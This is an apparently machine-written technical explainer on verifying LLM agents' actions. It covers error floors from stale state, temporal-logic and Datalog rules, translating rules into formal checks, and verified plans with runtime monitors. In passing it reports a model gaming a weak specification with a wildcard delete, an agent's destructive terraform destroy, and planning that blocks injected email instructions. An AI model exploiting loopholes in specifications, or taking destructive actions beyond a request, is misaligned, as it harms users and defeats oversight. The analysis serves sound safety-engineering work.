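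Most of the improvement came at the first stage, where failures fell from 66 to 57. Failures at the policy stage fell only from 21 to 19. When the same small model could instead see the verifier's error messages and retry up to three times, 62.9% of the requests passed. So using the verifier on each new configuration helped more than using it to improve the prompt, and also identified the configurations that were still wrong.

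### What the prompt leaves out

Some of the policy failures in Jouini's study came mainly from missing information rather than the wording of instructions. GPT-4o, a larger model, still failed the policy check on 14 requests after its retries. Eleven of these passed once the prompt included the policy text. In many cases, the policy required a specific resource name that the request had not mentioned.

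*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) gives a general account of such failures. It treats the prompt as a channel that carries limited information about the task. If the possible tasks differ in more ways than the channel can convey, the model cannot distinguish some tasks that need different answers. The average error then has a positive lower bound that more data, better optimisation or a larger model cannot remove.

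Their example is a patient whose pain has a true severity between 0 and 1 but who reports it on a ten-point scale, so each point covers a range of 0.1. The model's best guess is the middle of the range, which leaves an average squared error of 0.1²/12, or about 0.0008, even with unlimited data. Similarly, if two requests for storage have identical wording but the company's rules require different names, no shared prompt can get both right.

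Restrictions on what the model may output create a second floor on the model's error. If a clinical system must never report more than a 70% chance that a case is urgent, it will be wrong about a case whose true chance is 90%, even if its underlying estimate is exactly right. Mguni and colleagues also derive PAC-Bayes bounds in which the estimation error shrinks with more data but both floors remain.

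The floor in the theorem usually comes from facts that nobody put in the prompt, and seldom from the limits of language itself. Twenty tokens from a 50,000-token vocabulary can distinguish 50,000²⁰ messages, far more than any company has tasks. The paper suggests that external memory and other sources of information could lower the floor. For example, an agent could look up the naming rules, which an optimiser can't supply by changing only the wording.

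### A guarantee about form

One guarantee does hold for every prompt that an optimiser might write, and it concerns the format of the agent's output. In a multi-agent system, one agent may write a short structured block that names the agent to act next, and an ordinary program reads the block and passes the work on. If the instructions for this block are in the prompt that the optimiser edits, an attempt to improve the content can break the format.

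Zhang, Murtaza and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Data Flow Separation*, saw this happen when they applied TextGrad to whole prompts. In a system that writes reviews of scientific papers, the share of runs that finished without a format or routing error fell to 0%. In one that rates applicants for life insurance, it fell to 56.7%. Their remedy divides each output into a control object, which the program reads, and a free-text message, which only the agents and the optimiser read. They prove that no prompt and no input can cause an unhandled error in parsing, validation or routing if three conditions hold:

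1. The program decides what happens next from a valid control object alone, and every valid object leads to an existing agent or to a stop.
2. The format instructions are in a part of the prompt that the optimiser can neither read nor edit.
3. If the model writes an invalid object, the program asks again a limited number of times, then uses a valid default or stops with a reported failure.

The proof works because the program rejects anything invalid before acting on it, whatever the model writes. This depends mostly on the third condition. An optimised prompt could still contain advice that conflicts with the protected instructions, and the model might then write only invalid objects. Each would end in a default or a reported failure, so the theorem would still hold, but the agent would achieve nothing. Protecting the format instructions makes this unlikely in practice. In the review system,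 it raised the share of valid runs from 0% to 100%, even without retries.

Applied to the storage agent, the theorem guarantees that the program acts only on well-formed calls. If the control object must contain either "delete" or "keep" and the name of an existing file, no prompt can make the program act on anything else. A prompt can still lead the agent to choose "delete" for a locked file. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their insurance results illustrate it. Every run was valid, but only 36.7% of the ratings matched the underwriters'. The storage agent's default should be "keep", because the program will carry out the default whenever the model repeatedly fails to produce a valid object.

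## Why does live state limit any model, however well trained?

Training and prompt optimisation make an agent's errors rarer, but some errors would remain even if the model were perfect. Suppose the storage agent always makes the best choice that its observations allow. It reads the job table, the approval and the lock, finds no reason to keep f, and writes the call to delete it. The deletion happens thirty seconds after the agent reads the state. If another team submits a job that uses f in that time, the deletion is wrong, and nothing the agent read could have revealed the problem.

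### Two states behind one observation

Let o be everything the agent has read when it chooses its action, and suppose the live state when the action takes effect is either s₁ or s₂. In s₁, nothing relevant has changed, so the agent should delete f as the user asked. In s₂, a new job refers to f, so the agent should keep it. Let A(s₁) and A(s₂) be the sets of correct actions in each state, and assume they have no action in common. Given o, s₂ has probability q and s₁ has probability 1 − q.

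The policy chooses an action from o alone, perhaps with some randomness, so it behaves the same way in both states. Let p₁ be the probability that it chooses an action in A(s₁), and p₂ the probability that it chooses one in A(s₂). Because the sets do not overlap, p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1. The probability of an error is

(1 − q)(1 − p₁) + q(1 − p₂) = 1 − [(1 − q)p₁ + q·p₂]

The part in brackets is largest when the policy puts all its probability on the likelier state, and it then equals max(q, 1 − q). So for every policy,

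Pr(error | o) ≥ min(q, 1 − q)

With more than two possible states, the floor on the error rate is one minus the probability that the best single action is correct. Training and prompting can lower a model's error rate to this floor by changing p₁ and p₂. They cannot lower it further, because for a given delay, q depends on what other people and programs do to the company's systems.

Mguni and colleagues' floor for prompts also came from missing information, but a company could lower it by adding the missing facts to the prompt. Here the missing fact may not exist yet, just as nobody had submitted the job when the agent read the job table.

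### How high the floor is

Suppose that changes that would make the deletion wrong arrive at random, on average once an hour. The probability that at least one arrives in a gap of t seconds is

q = 1 − exp(−t/3600)

Since q is far below one half, the best policy is to delete the file every time and accept an error rate of q.

| Gap between reading and deletion | q | Wrong deletions in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
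| 30 seconds | 0.83% | 83 |
| 5 seconds | 0.14% | 14 |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.003% | 0.3 |

To cut wrong deletions to one in 10,000, the company would need a gap of about a third of a second, which is less time than a language model usually takes to write a call. Only changes the agent cannot foresee count towards q. If an approval expires at noon, an agent with a clock can allow for the delay by stopping a minute early.

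The agent can also avoid errors by declining to act. If it declines a share r of the requests, the floor on wrong actions falls to (1 − r) · min(q, 1 − q). With a 30-second gap, the agent would have to decline almost 99% of requests to cut wrong deletions from 83 to one. Nearly all of these refusals would be benign blocks, since the deletions would have been correct. The agent cannot decline only the 83 wrong deletions because all 10,000 requests look the same to it.

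### Reading the state again

If the agent checks again just before it deletes the file, a wrong deletion is much less likely, as the table shows, but some time always passes between the last reading and the effect. The second reading may also be out of date when it arrives. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes "delayed visibility", in which a system has already changed but a read still returns the old state because the copies have not yet been updated. If the job table lags by five seconds, a check made 0.1 seconds before the deletion returns the state from 5.1 seconds before it, and the expected number of wrong deletions rises from 0.3 to 14 in 10,000.

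The systems could instead notify the agent of changes. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on multiple agents sharing the same systems, treats a fresh read and a pushed message as the two ways to update an agent's view. But a message also takes time to arrive, and it may come after the model has sent its call.

Replacing the model with a conventional program shortens the gap, because a program can check a condition in milliseconds. But the inequality still applies to anything that decides from earlier readings, including a checker that reads the state, approves the call and passes it to another system to carry out. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) forced changes into the gap after such a check and got unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as with no check. Their larger models did no better on hidden changes than the small ones.

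The argument does not apply to tasks in which all the relevant state is in the prompt and stays fixed. If an agent edits a private copy of a document, q is zero and a perfect model would make no errors of this kind. Real models still make errors on such tasks, though better training could in principle remove them. In experiments with file commands, *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports that putting the correct state in the prompt was not enough to make an agent's action safe when the agent answered without reasoning first.

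### An action that is right in both states

The derivation depends on the assumption that s₁ and s₂ have no correct action in common. A tool's designer can sometimes make that assumption false by providing a call that is correct in both states. For example, a storage system could offer the call "delete f if no job refers to it", and check the condition and delete the file in one indivisible step. The system would delete the file in s₁ and refuse in s₂, so the agent could make this call without knowing which state holds.

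The gap disappears because no other program can act between the check and the effect. Only a check joined to the effect in this way removes the gap completely, and it covers only facts that the storage system can keep from changing during the step. The company keeps its approvals in another service, so joining the approval check to the deletion is harder.

How an agent describes a code edit affects how much the edit depends on the file's live state. The agent can describe it by position ("replace lines 40 to 52") or by content ("find this passage and replace it with that one"). If somebody adds a line at the top of the file after the agent has read it, the edit by position overwrites the wrong lines, while the edit by content still applies to the intended passage or returns an error.

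In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) measured the difference with 640 edits to 224 Python files. For each edit, he constructed the correct final file, then changed the original in ways that might happen between reading and editing, such as moving the target down a line or altering the indentation. Each trial could end in success, a clean failure reported to the agent, or a *silent failure*, where the edit changes the wrong thing and raises no error.

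After the text shifted by one line, edits by line number never succeeded and silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits that had to match the quoted passage exactly never failed silently, but only 17.6% of them succeeded across the altered files. Allowing approximate matches raised the success rate to 97.7%, with silent failures in 2.3% of trials. Silent failures rose to 39% when one edit changed two separate places. Althoubi built a tool that accepts an approximate match only if it is close and clearly better than the next-best match. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but completed only about half of the single-place edits to altered files.

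Althoubi made the changes deliberately, so these figures don't measure how often agents corrupt files in practice, but they show that the form of an action can matter more than the quality of the model that chose it. A perfect model that could edit only by line number would still damage any file whose lines shifted after the model read it. Matching the content can also fail if the editing program reads the file, finds the passage and writes the result in separate steps, because the file can change between them, though this gap is usually very short.

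### When the systems stop resembling the tests

Changing systems also weaken the average-case bounds that training and prompt testing can provide, because conditions in use may stop matching those in the test. Suppose the company tests its agent in a quiet month, when changes that matter arrive once every ten hours. With a 30-second gap, a perfect model would make about 8 wrong deletions in 10,000 and could pass a limit of 0.1%. The company then moves its overnight jobs to a new scheduler, and such changes arrive ten times an hour. The model would now make about 800 wrong deletions in 10,000 on average, even though the weights, the prompt and the requests are the same.

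A standard inequality shows how much similarity a bound needs:

error rate in use ≤ error rate under test conditions + D

D is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If D is 1%, a tested limit of 0.1% guarantees only a limit of 1.1%. The original limit stays meaningful only if D is around 0.1% or less, but a company can't measure how far next month's conditions will be from this month's.

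The test runs may not be independent either. A thousand runs on one quiet afternoon share the same systems and light traffic, so they provide much less information about other days than a thousand independent samples would. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists dependent traces and drift after deployment among the open problems for probabilistic guarantees. It also argues more generally that some facts needed for safety become available only during execution.

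*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that the problem also affects comparisons between models. In its tasks, an event partway through, such as a price change or a blocked route, makes the original plan unworkable. All four models compared scored lower on these tasks than on versions in which nothing changed, and their ranking differed substantially between the two. A company that chose the best model on static tests could therefore choose the wrong one for its own systems.

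### Proving properties of the network itself

A neural network is a long calculation with fixed weights, so one can in principle prove, without relying on test samples, that every input of a certain kind leads to an output of a certain kind. In 2017 Katz and colleagues did this with a program called Reluplex, for small networks that generate collision-avoidance advice for aircraft. Each network had 300 artificial neurons of the type that makes such proofs difficult. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so in the worst case the time any known method takes grows exponentially with the size of the network.

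Later tools can handle larger networks, but mostly for narrow properties, such as whether a slight change to an image alters its classification. The models that run agents have billions of weights, and no current method can prove a useful property of such a model for every possible prompt. Even stating the property is difficult. The aircraft networks take a few numbers, such as distance and speed, while the storage agent reads text, and nobody has precisely defined all the texts that report a locked file.

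A successful proof would also not lower the minimum error rate, because it would cover only how the model maps prompts to actions. At best, it would show that the model always chooses the action most likely to be correct given what it has read. In the example with a 30-second gap, such a model still makes 83 wrong deletions in 10,000.

### What current models do when the state changes

Current models also make many avoidable errors. Grigorev's accident was probably one of these. His agent had replaced the new state file with the old one, so it could have worked out that `terraform destroy` would delete more than the duplicates.

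*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of error directly. Its web applications showed an agent a value, then changed the stored value on a later request, before the agent made its decision. The agent could visit the page with the correct value throughout. In one workflow, the agent had to book a clinic appointment, and the location of a session changed. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0 of 16 tasks without help. When the confirmation page included a reminder to check and a link to the source, the model succeeded in 2, and it followed the link in only one of the 16 runs. When the page displayed the new location, the model succeeded in 15.

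In the second workflow, the agent approved insurance claims, and a policy limit changed before the agent calculated the payment. Opus 5 reread the policy every time and got all ten claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got one right, but nine when the approval page showed the current policy. Sonnet's improvement was statistically significant in the planned test, but not after a correction for all twelve tests in the paper. The claims instructions mentioned the policy in force at approval, which may have encouraged rereading. The rates are rough because each task was run only once per condition, but Opus 5's results show that a model can check reliably in one workflow and hardly ever in another.

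Rereading and careful thought both take time, and the outside systems may keep changing meanwhile. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of this delay in a simulated smartphone whose clock runs while the model thinks. One task asks the agent to message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody has replied after three minutes. GPT-5 with its highest reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42.1%, but scored 0.0% on the time-sensitive tasks. Its score on those tasks rose to 34.4% when the time it spent generating text didn't count. With minimal reasoning, it scored 5.2% under the normal clock. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may be faster, but more thinking still means a longer gap between reading the state and acting on it, and so a higher floor on errors.

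Some changes reach the agent only indirectly. *STALE* (2026) tests whether models recognise when a later observation implies that something in their memory is out of date, and the best model's overall accuracy was 55.2%. Hui and colleagues found a similar weakness even when a tool returned an error. In a typical failure, the agent kept retrying a route that had become blocked, with nearly the same arguments, instead of checking what had changed. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.39% of their 227 tasks.

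Training can reduce these failures. Hui and colleagues had a language model edit records of successful runs so that the agent in each record diagnosed the change, refreshed its view of the state and verified the final result. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on these records and then by reinforcement learning, scored 27.17% on the benchmark, compared with 10.57% before this training. The model learned from the records to check the state again after something had gone wrong. This helps when the state has already changed, but it doesn't protect against a change that happens after the last check.

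## How are rules turned into conditions a machine can check?

Training cannot guarantee that a model's actions are correct, so guaranteeing each action requires a separate program to check it. That program can evaluate only precise conditions, but companies write their rules for people. The storage company's handbook might read: "Never delete a file that is still in use, and always get the owner's approval first." A new employee could work with this, but a program can't check it until someone defines what counts as "in use", how long an approval lasts and whether the owner can take it back.

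### A condition on the state

Suppose the company decides that a file is in use if a job refers to it or a process has locked it. It also decides that an approval lasts until its expiry date unless the owner revokes it. The precondition for deleting f in the live state s is then

no job in s refers to f ∧ ¬locked(f, s) ∧ approved(f, s) ∧ time(s) < approval_expiry(f, s)

where approved(f, s) means that the authorisation service holds an approval for f that the owner has not revoked. The company's original three conditions did not mention revocation. Gaps like this can come to light when someone has to define a word such as "approval".

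### A condition on the history

The precondition describes a single moment, but other rules concern the order of events. Some services log approvals and revocations but don't record which approvals are current, so the rule for them becomes "approval was obtained earlier and has not been revoked since".

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977, can express this. About a third of the studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed use LTL or a related logic. A formula is true or false at each position in a trace, and its operators refer to other positions:

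| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G φ | φ holds now and at every later position |
| F φ | φ holds now or at some later position |
| φ S ψ | ψ held at some position up to now, and φ has held at every position since |

The approval rule is then

G( delete(f) → ( ¬revoke(f) S approve(f) ) )

A trace with the events approve, revoke, delete breaks the rule because the revocation comes after the only approval. If the owner approves again before the deletion, the trace satisfies the rule.

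Obligations use F, which means "eventually", so the liveness property "every request eventually gets an answer" is written G(request → F answer). Because an agent's run ends, Dantas and colleagues evaluate plans with a finite-trace version of LTL, in which the answer must come before the trace ends. LTL can express the order of events but not the time between them, so a rule such as "within thirty days" needs an extension with time limits.

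As with the rule about lock checks, a run can satisfy this formula while the live state forbids the deletion. That happens if the owner revokes the approval directly in the authorisation service and nothing adds a revoke event to the agent's trace.

### Conditions on data and where it came from

In its basic form, LTL treats delete(f) as a single fact, so a company with a million files would need a million formulas. *First-order* conditions avoid this by using variables that stand for any file, job or call. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write them in Datalog, a language for querying databases. The conclusion is on the left and the conditions are on the right:

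Deny(a) :- Deletes(a, f), InUse(f).

This blocks action a if it deletes a file that is in use. Two more lines define "in use":

InUse(f) :- RefersTo(j, f).
InUse(f) :- Contains(d, f), InUse(d).

The second line covers a job j that refers to a folder d containing the file at any depth. A search for the file's name would miss such a job. Datalog also suits checks that must run before every call, because evaluation always finishes and gives a single verdict.

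Datalog treats any fact missing from its database as false, so a rule's wording matters. The rule "Deny the deletion if the file is locked" allows the deletion when the lock service fails to report, because the database then has no record of a lock. The rule "Deny the deletion unless a check returned 'unlocked'" blocks the deletion in that case.

A *value-flow* condition restricts where a value may come from. For example, a company might allow a refund only if the amount came from a price lookup for the same order:

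Allow(a) :- Refund(a, order, x), PriceResult(c, order, x), DependsOn(a, c).

Because x appears twice, the two amounts must match. This check is necessary because Palumbo and colleagues' system records a dependency whenever one event *may* have influenced another. If a model looked up a price of $40 and then wrote a refund of $400, the system would still record the refund as depending on the lookup. Extra dependencies do less harm in their main example, a rule that blocks an outgoing email if it depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. There, they can only cause unnecessary blocks.

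### How well do language models translate rules?

Writing such conditions takes expertise that many companies lack, so developers ask language models to translate the rules. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for translating English into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem file gives a starting state and a goal, and a planning program searches for steps that lead from one to the other. Dantas and colleagues cite *Planetarium*'s result that 24.8% to 34.2% of translations had the right meaning.

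The benchmark pairs 145,918 English descriptions with correct PDDL files. The researchers generated the pairs from templates in three toy domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Some descriptions list every fact ("b1 is on the table"), while others summarise ("all blocks are in a single tower"). Because different files can describe the same problem, the researchers turned each file into a graph, added the facts that its goal implies, and tested whether the model's graph had the same structure as the reference's. They proved that a translation passes this test exactly when it is equivalent to the reference.

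Without further training, GPT-4o wrote files that a parser could read 96.1% of the time and a planner could solve 94.4% of the time, but only 24.8% of the files described the right problem. So in about 70% of cases, a planner could have found a valid plan for the wrong problem. Gemma 2 27B, an open model, got the best score, 34.2%, after training on the benchmark's examples.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for current models and ordinary rules. Many of the errors came from models adding object types that the test domains did not use, which is more a formatting mistake than a misunderstanding. The benchmark also had faults. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) found that 3,086 of the floor-tile descriptions, half of that domain, did not match their reference answers. They make up about 19% of the test set,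 so they could explain only part of GPT-4o's 75% error rate.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports better results, with current models scoring close to perfect on most of its requirements, particularly those with a clear trigger and response. But on one requirement, models often wrote the if-then operator backwards. For the storage agent, "delete only if approved" is delete → approved. The reverse, approved → delete, would require the agent to delete every approved file and would let it delete unapproved ones.

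Some requests have no correct translation. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) collected 90 goals from a company's employees, more than half written by people who had never used PDDL. The test set is balanced so that PDDL cannot express 45 of the goals. For these, a translator should report that the goal cannot be expressed, since any valid PDDL file would describe a different goal.

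### How certain is the evidence?

Dantas and colleagues assessed the evidence on translating rules into checkable conditions as part of a systematic review of how researchers specify, verify and enforce safety for agents. They followed the PRISMA 2020 reporting standard. In May 2026 they searched six databases, and one reviewer screened 71 records and kept 38 studies. In September, three of them repeated the search and screened the results. The three agreed well (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the new search returned only 13 of the 38 studies and found ten eligible ones that the first had missed.

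The authors then used GRADE, a scale for the certainty of evidence, to rate nine main claims. They gave seven the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The Planetarium result is among these because it rests on a single benchmark in toy domains. They rated two claims "Moderate". One of them is that models write grammatically valid LTL more than 90% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure whether the formulas have the intended meaning. The ratings are also fairly generous, because the authors started every claim at "High", although GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at "Low".

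The low ratings apply more to the numbers than to whether the problem exists. None of the 38 studies showed a rate of errors in meaning below 10% on open-ended tasks. Even a translator that got each clause right 95% of the time would get a whole 20-clause rulebook right only about 36% of the time, assuming errors are independent.

### Proofs against the wrong formula

Suppose a translator drops the revocation clause and returns a formula that requires only an earlier approval. A verifier proves that the agent's plan satisfies this formula. The agent then deletes a file whose owner had revoked the approval the day before. The proof is valid, but it is about a different rule from the company's. It could do harm if the company trusts it and stops reviewing deletions by hand. Palumbo and colleagues exclude such cases from their guarantee by assuming that the formal rules express what the user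 intended.

People are more likely to notice when a formula is too strict than when it is too weak. Users complain if a formula blocks harmless actions, but one that is too weak can go unnoticed until it allows a wrong action that causes damage.

The tools that process a specification seldom catch such errors. A solver reports syntax errors, but it doesn't flag other mistakes in a specification that runs. Asking a language model to look for the remaining errors can introduce new ones. In Vaccarino and colleagues' tests of four models on logic, planning and scheduling-type problems, self-review broke 11.8% of the specifications that had been correct.

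An alternative to having the model review its own specifications is to use fixed checks, such as comparing the number of objects in the English text with the number in the specification. The model repairs only the errors these checks find, and the system keeps a repair only if it reduces the total weight of those errors. This reduced the share of correct specifications that the model broke to 1.3%, and accuracy was 8.7 percentage points higher than with the model's own review. However, the checks cannot prove that a specification has the right meaning.

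### Machine drafts and human review

The usual remedy is to let a model draft the rules and have a person compare them with the original, clause by clause. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes such a process for rules about who may access what:

1. The model reads each sentence and fills in a fixed form.
2. An ordinary program compiles the forms into formal rules. Each rule keeps the identifier of the sentence it came from.
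3. Fixed checks look for badly formed rules and signs of misreading. A model also writes each rule back into English and compares it with the original sentence.
4. A person reviews the flagged rules and accepts or corrects the draft before the system enforces it.

Keeping the link to the sentence makes the review manageable, because the person can compare one clause with one rule. The flagging is the weak point, because if the model misreads a sentence and repeats the mistake when comparing, the person may never look at the rule.

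Structural checks alone can remove many bad draft rules. *NOMOS* (2026), a compiler for rules about tool calls, found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules a model extracted from an airline's policy document and 13% of those from a retailer's. It reduced 79 airline candidates to ten rules and 53 retail candidates to five, and reported every rejection and repair. A reviewer would need that report as well as the final rules, since a discarded candidate might have been necessary. Rules that are acceptable alone can also conflict. If one rule allows tool A only after tool B has run, and another allows B only after A, the agent can use neither tool.

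Recorded runs can expose rules that are too strict. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a model wrote code to check an airline agent's changes to a database, and the code wrongly flagged 11.3% of correct changes. The researchers ran the code on logs from training tasks and showed the model up to 16 of the flagged calls and the relevant records. After one round of repairs, the false alarm rate on held-out tasks fell to 1.4%. This method cannot find missing rules, because they don't flag any calls. Testers can find some of them by deliberately changing the state between a check and an action.

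In *interwhen* (2026), a model writes a specification in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and then writes the checking program and a proof that the program matches the specification. Because of the proof, people do not need to inspect the program, but they still have to confirm that the specification matches the written rules and that the rules do not conflict.

### How many rules can a program enforce?

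Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied the limits of such checks. They first reviewed 80 agent safety and security benchmarks. In 61% of them, the designers gave the agent no safety or security requirements, and in another 24% they gave only general goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe". Only seven had requirements precise enough to check.

The researchers then examined the requirements for three agents. Those for an airline agent and an in-car assistant came from existing benchmarks, while language models wrote those for a medical-records assistant as part of the study. The researchers judged that ordinary programs could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), including 86% of the benchmark requirements and 60% of the medical ones. The share could be lower for a typical company handbook, because the benchmarks used were among the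 few with precise rules.

Most of the 93 rules need only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it, or showing the customer a fixed confirmation message. Only five, all in the medical set, need temporal logic or tracking of information flow. A simple check may still depend on specialist knowledge, however. The researchers left out ten of the medical checks because they did not know details such as the right dosage units for each drug.

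They tested the checks on agents that already had the full rules in their prompts. The table shows the share of tasks in which an agent broke at least one enforceable rule without the checks, and the share it completed with and without them.

| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Completed, no checks | Completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
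| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks in place, violations necessarily fell to zero, because the same code blocked and counted them. The change in task completion is more informative. The gains were statistically significant for the in-car and medical agents, but those for the airline agents could be due to chance. The medical agent's 67% completion rate was also not significantly higher than the 64% it reached with the benchmark's original, more general tools. Some tasks completed without checks may have involved a violation, so the rate of completion without violations rose by at least as much as the overall completion rate.

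Hong and colleagues suggest that the checks helped because each refusal came with an explanation, which let the agent try a permitted alternative. But in another trial that Dantas and colleagues review, agents that were blocked rarely then finished the task safely.

### Rules that resist formalisation

The other 33 requirements fell into four groups. Some concern tone, such as a rule that a medical assistant should remain neutral. Others forbid the agent to give information that neither the user nor a tool has provided, and checking these requires judging the meaning of what the agent writes. A third group prescribes the order of a conversation, such as asking for a customer's details before the details of the trip. A company could enforce this order by giving each stage to a separate agent, but it would have to redesign the system.

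The last group depends on common sense, often about what a person intends. This can be hard to define. In one benchmark for sales assistants, the agent is supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead counts as qualified "considering recent discussions", but in another task it is supposed to answer nearly the same question. Hong and colleagues could not find a single rule that fitted both tasks.

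For such requirements, a company can have a second language model judge each message, but that model then becomes part of the trusted base. The company can also replace the rule with a narrower one. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and the researchers suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". A program can enforce this narrower rule perfectly, but it would also block compensation for a customer who asked for "some money back". It would not stop the agent from promising compensation in a message, because it only blocks the compensation tools.

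## Can a plan be proved correct before it is carried out?

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel her flight and book another, and the agent decides to pay for the new booking with two travel certificates, though the airline allows only one per booking. A program that checks each call as the agent makes it would allow the cancellation and then block the booking, leaving the customer without a flight. If the agent had first written out its whole plan, a program could have found the problem before the agent cancelled anything.

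*Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) calls this approach "generate, verify, then execute". The model writes a plan in a restricted language instead of calling tools directly. An ordinary program, the verifier, then tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises the plan. Because the model writes the plan before it reads any emails or records, an attacker's instruction hidden in an email can't add steps to the plan.

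As in Tan's training tasks, the model may exploit a weak specification. In Meijer's example, a user asks for foo.txt and bar.txt to be deleted, and the model writes a plan with a single call, `delete_file("*.txt")`, which deletes every text file. If the stated goal is only that the two files are gone, this plan is provably correct. Meijer's remedy is to add a *frame condition* to the goal, like the storage agent's requirement that every other file stay unchanged. The tool's contract also needs a frame condition. Without it, the verifier could not prove that deleting the two files separately leaves the others unchanged.

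### Plans as guarded transition systems

Soteria, the system from He and colleagues, applies this approach to whole customer-service tasks. Its plans are *guarded transition systems*, made up of states, which are stages of a procedure, and transitions between them. Each transition can make one tool call and may have a *guard*, a condition that the data collected so far must meet before the plan can take that transition. The plan ends in an *accepting* state if the task is complete, or in a *halting* state if it cannot safely continue.

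Take a simplified version of the airline's rules, in which the agent may cancel a reservation only within 24 hours of booking and only after checking that the customer has not flown any part of it. A model might write this plan, where rid is the reservation number:

| State | Tool call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | resv = Get-Resv(rid) | CHECK_AGE |
| CHECK_AGE | hrs = Hours-Diff(resv.ts, time) | CHECK_RULES |
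| CHECK_RULES | none | DO_CANCEL if hrs ≤ 24, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED |
| DO_CANCEL | res = Cancel-Resv(rid, reason) | DONE |

DONE is an accepting state and NOT_PERMITTED is a halting state. The plan looks sensible, but it omits the check for flown flights.

### What the verifier checks

No tool has run yet, so the age of the booking is unknown. The verifier therefore works with a *symbolic state* Σ(s), a formula that describes every combination of values the plan's variables could have on reaching state s. Each tool call adds the tool's postcondition to the formula, and each guard adds its condition. Where two paths meet, the new formula says that one or the other description holds. In the example,

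Σ(CHECK_RULES) = Q_Get-Resv ∧ Q_Hours-Diff

Σ(DO_CANCEL) = Q_Get-Resv ∧ Q_Hours-Diff ∧ hrs ≤ 24

From these, Soteria generates *verification conditions*, formulas that must all hold if the plan is correct. They cover three properties.

The plan must meet every tool's precondition. For a call to tool a with arguments v, under guard g, the verifier has to prove

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P_a(v)

If Cancel-Resv required a non-empty reason, for example, the verifier would have to show that the plan always supplies one.

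The plan must also be able to make progress. Each state must be reachable, and at least one guard must hold whenever the plan has to choose a branch:

Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ

The example passes. If its guards had been hrs < 24 and hrs > 24, it would have got stuck on a booking made exactly 24 hours earlier.

Finally, every path must comply with the rules. Many rules concern earlier calls, so Soteria adds a *ghost state*, a record that exists only in the proof. It numbers the steps, logs the arguments and result of each relevant call, and tracks which tools' results contributed to each variable. The rule about flown flights becomes: for every entry i in the Cancel-Resv log, there is an entry j in the No-Flown log such that

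step(j) < step(i) ∧ rid(j) = rid(i) ∧ result(j) = true

The verifier must prove the formula at both terminal states. It holds at NOT_PERMITTED because the plan cancels nothing on that path. On the path to DONE, the Cancel-Resv log has one entry and the No-Flown log is empty, so the formula is false and Soteria rejects the plan before the agent calls any tools.

Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, the verification language that Tan used for training. Dafny's verifier then attempts the proof by turning the plan into formulas for an automatic solver. When a proof fails, the model receives the rule that caused the failure and can retry up to eight times. This plan needs both a call to No-Flown and a guard that allows the cancellation only if the call returns true.

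One proof covers every result that the tools' contracts allow, so it holds for both old and new bookings. However, Soteria does not allow a plan to loop back to an earlier state, and it gives the solver ten seconds for each state. If the solver runs out of time, the plan may still be correct, but Soteria has not proved it.

Long plans are harder to get right, so Soteria keeps a library of *sub-plans* for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. It verifies these in advance. A larger plan can use a sub-plan like a tool, and the verifier then uses only the sub-plan's contract. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed within the retry limit when the model could use sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 when it could not.

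### How the plan guides the agent

A language model still has to carry out the plan, and it may propose calls outside the plan. Soteria shows the agent a *worklist*, a flowchart of the remaining steps that gets shorter as results arrive. If the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, the branch that leads to the cancellation disappears. Soteria's runtime monitor still checks each call the agent proposes.

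If the agent skips the No-Flown check and tries to cancel reservation RES123, the monitor blocks the call and returns a message that No-Flown must come first. The worklist also shows No-Flown as the next step. The agent calls No-Flown, gets "true" and tries the cancellation again, which the monitor now allows. If the plan has no permitted branch left, the agent has to work out what to do next from the plan and the reason for the block.

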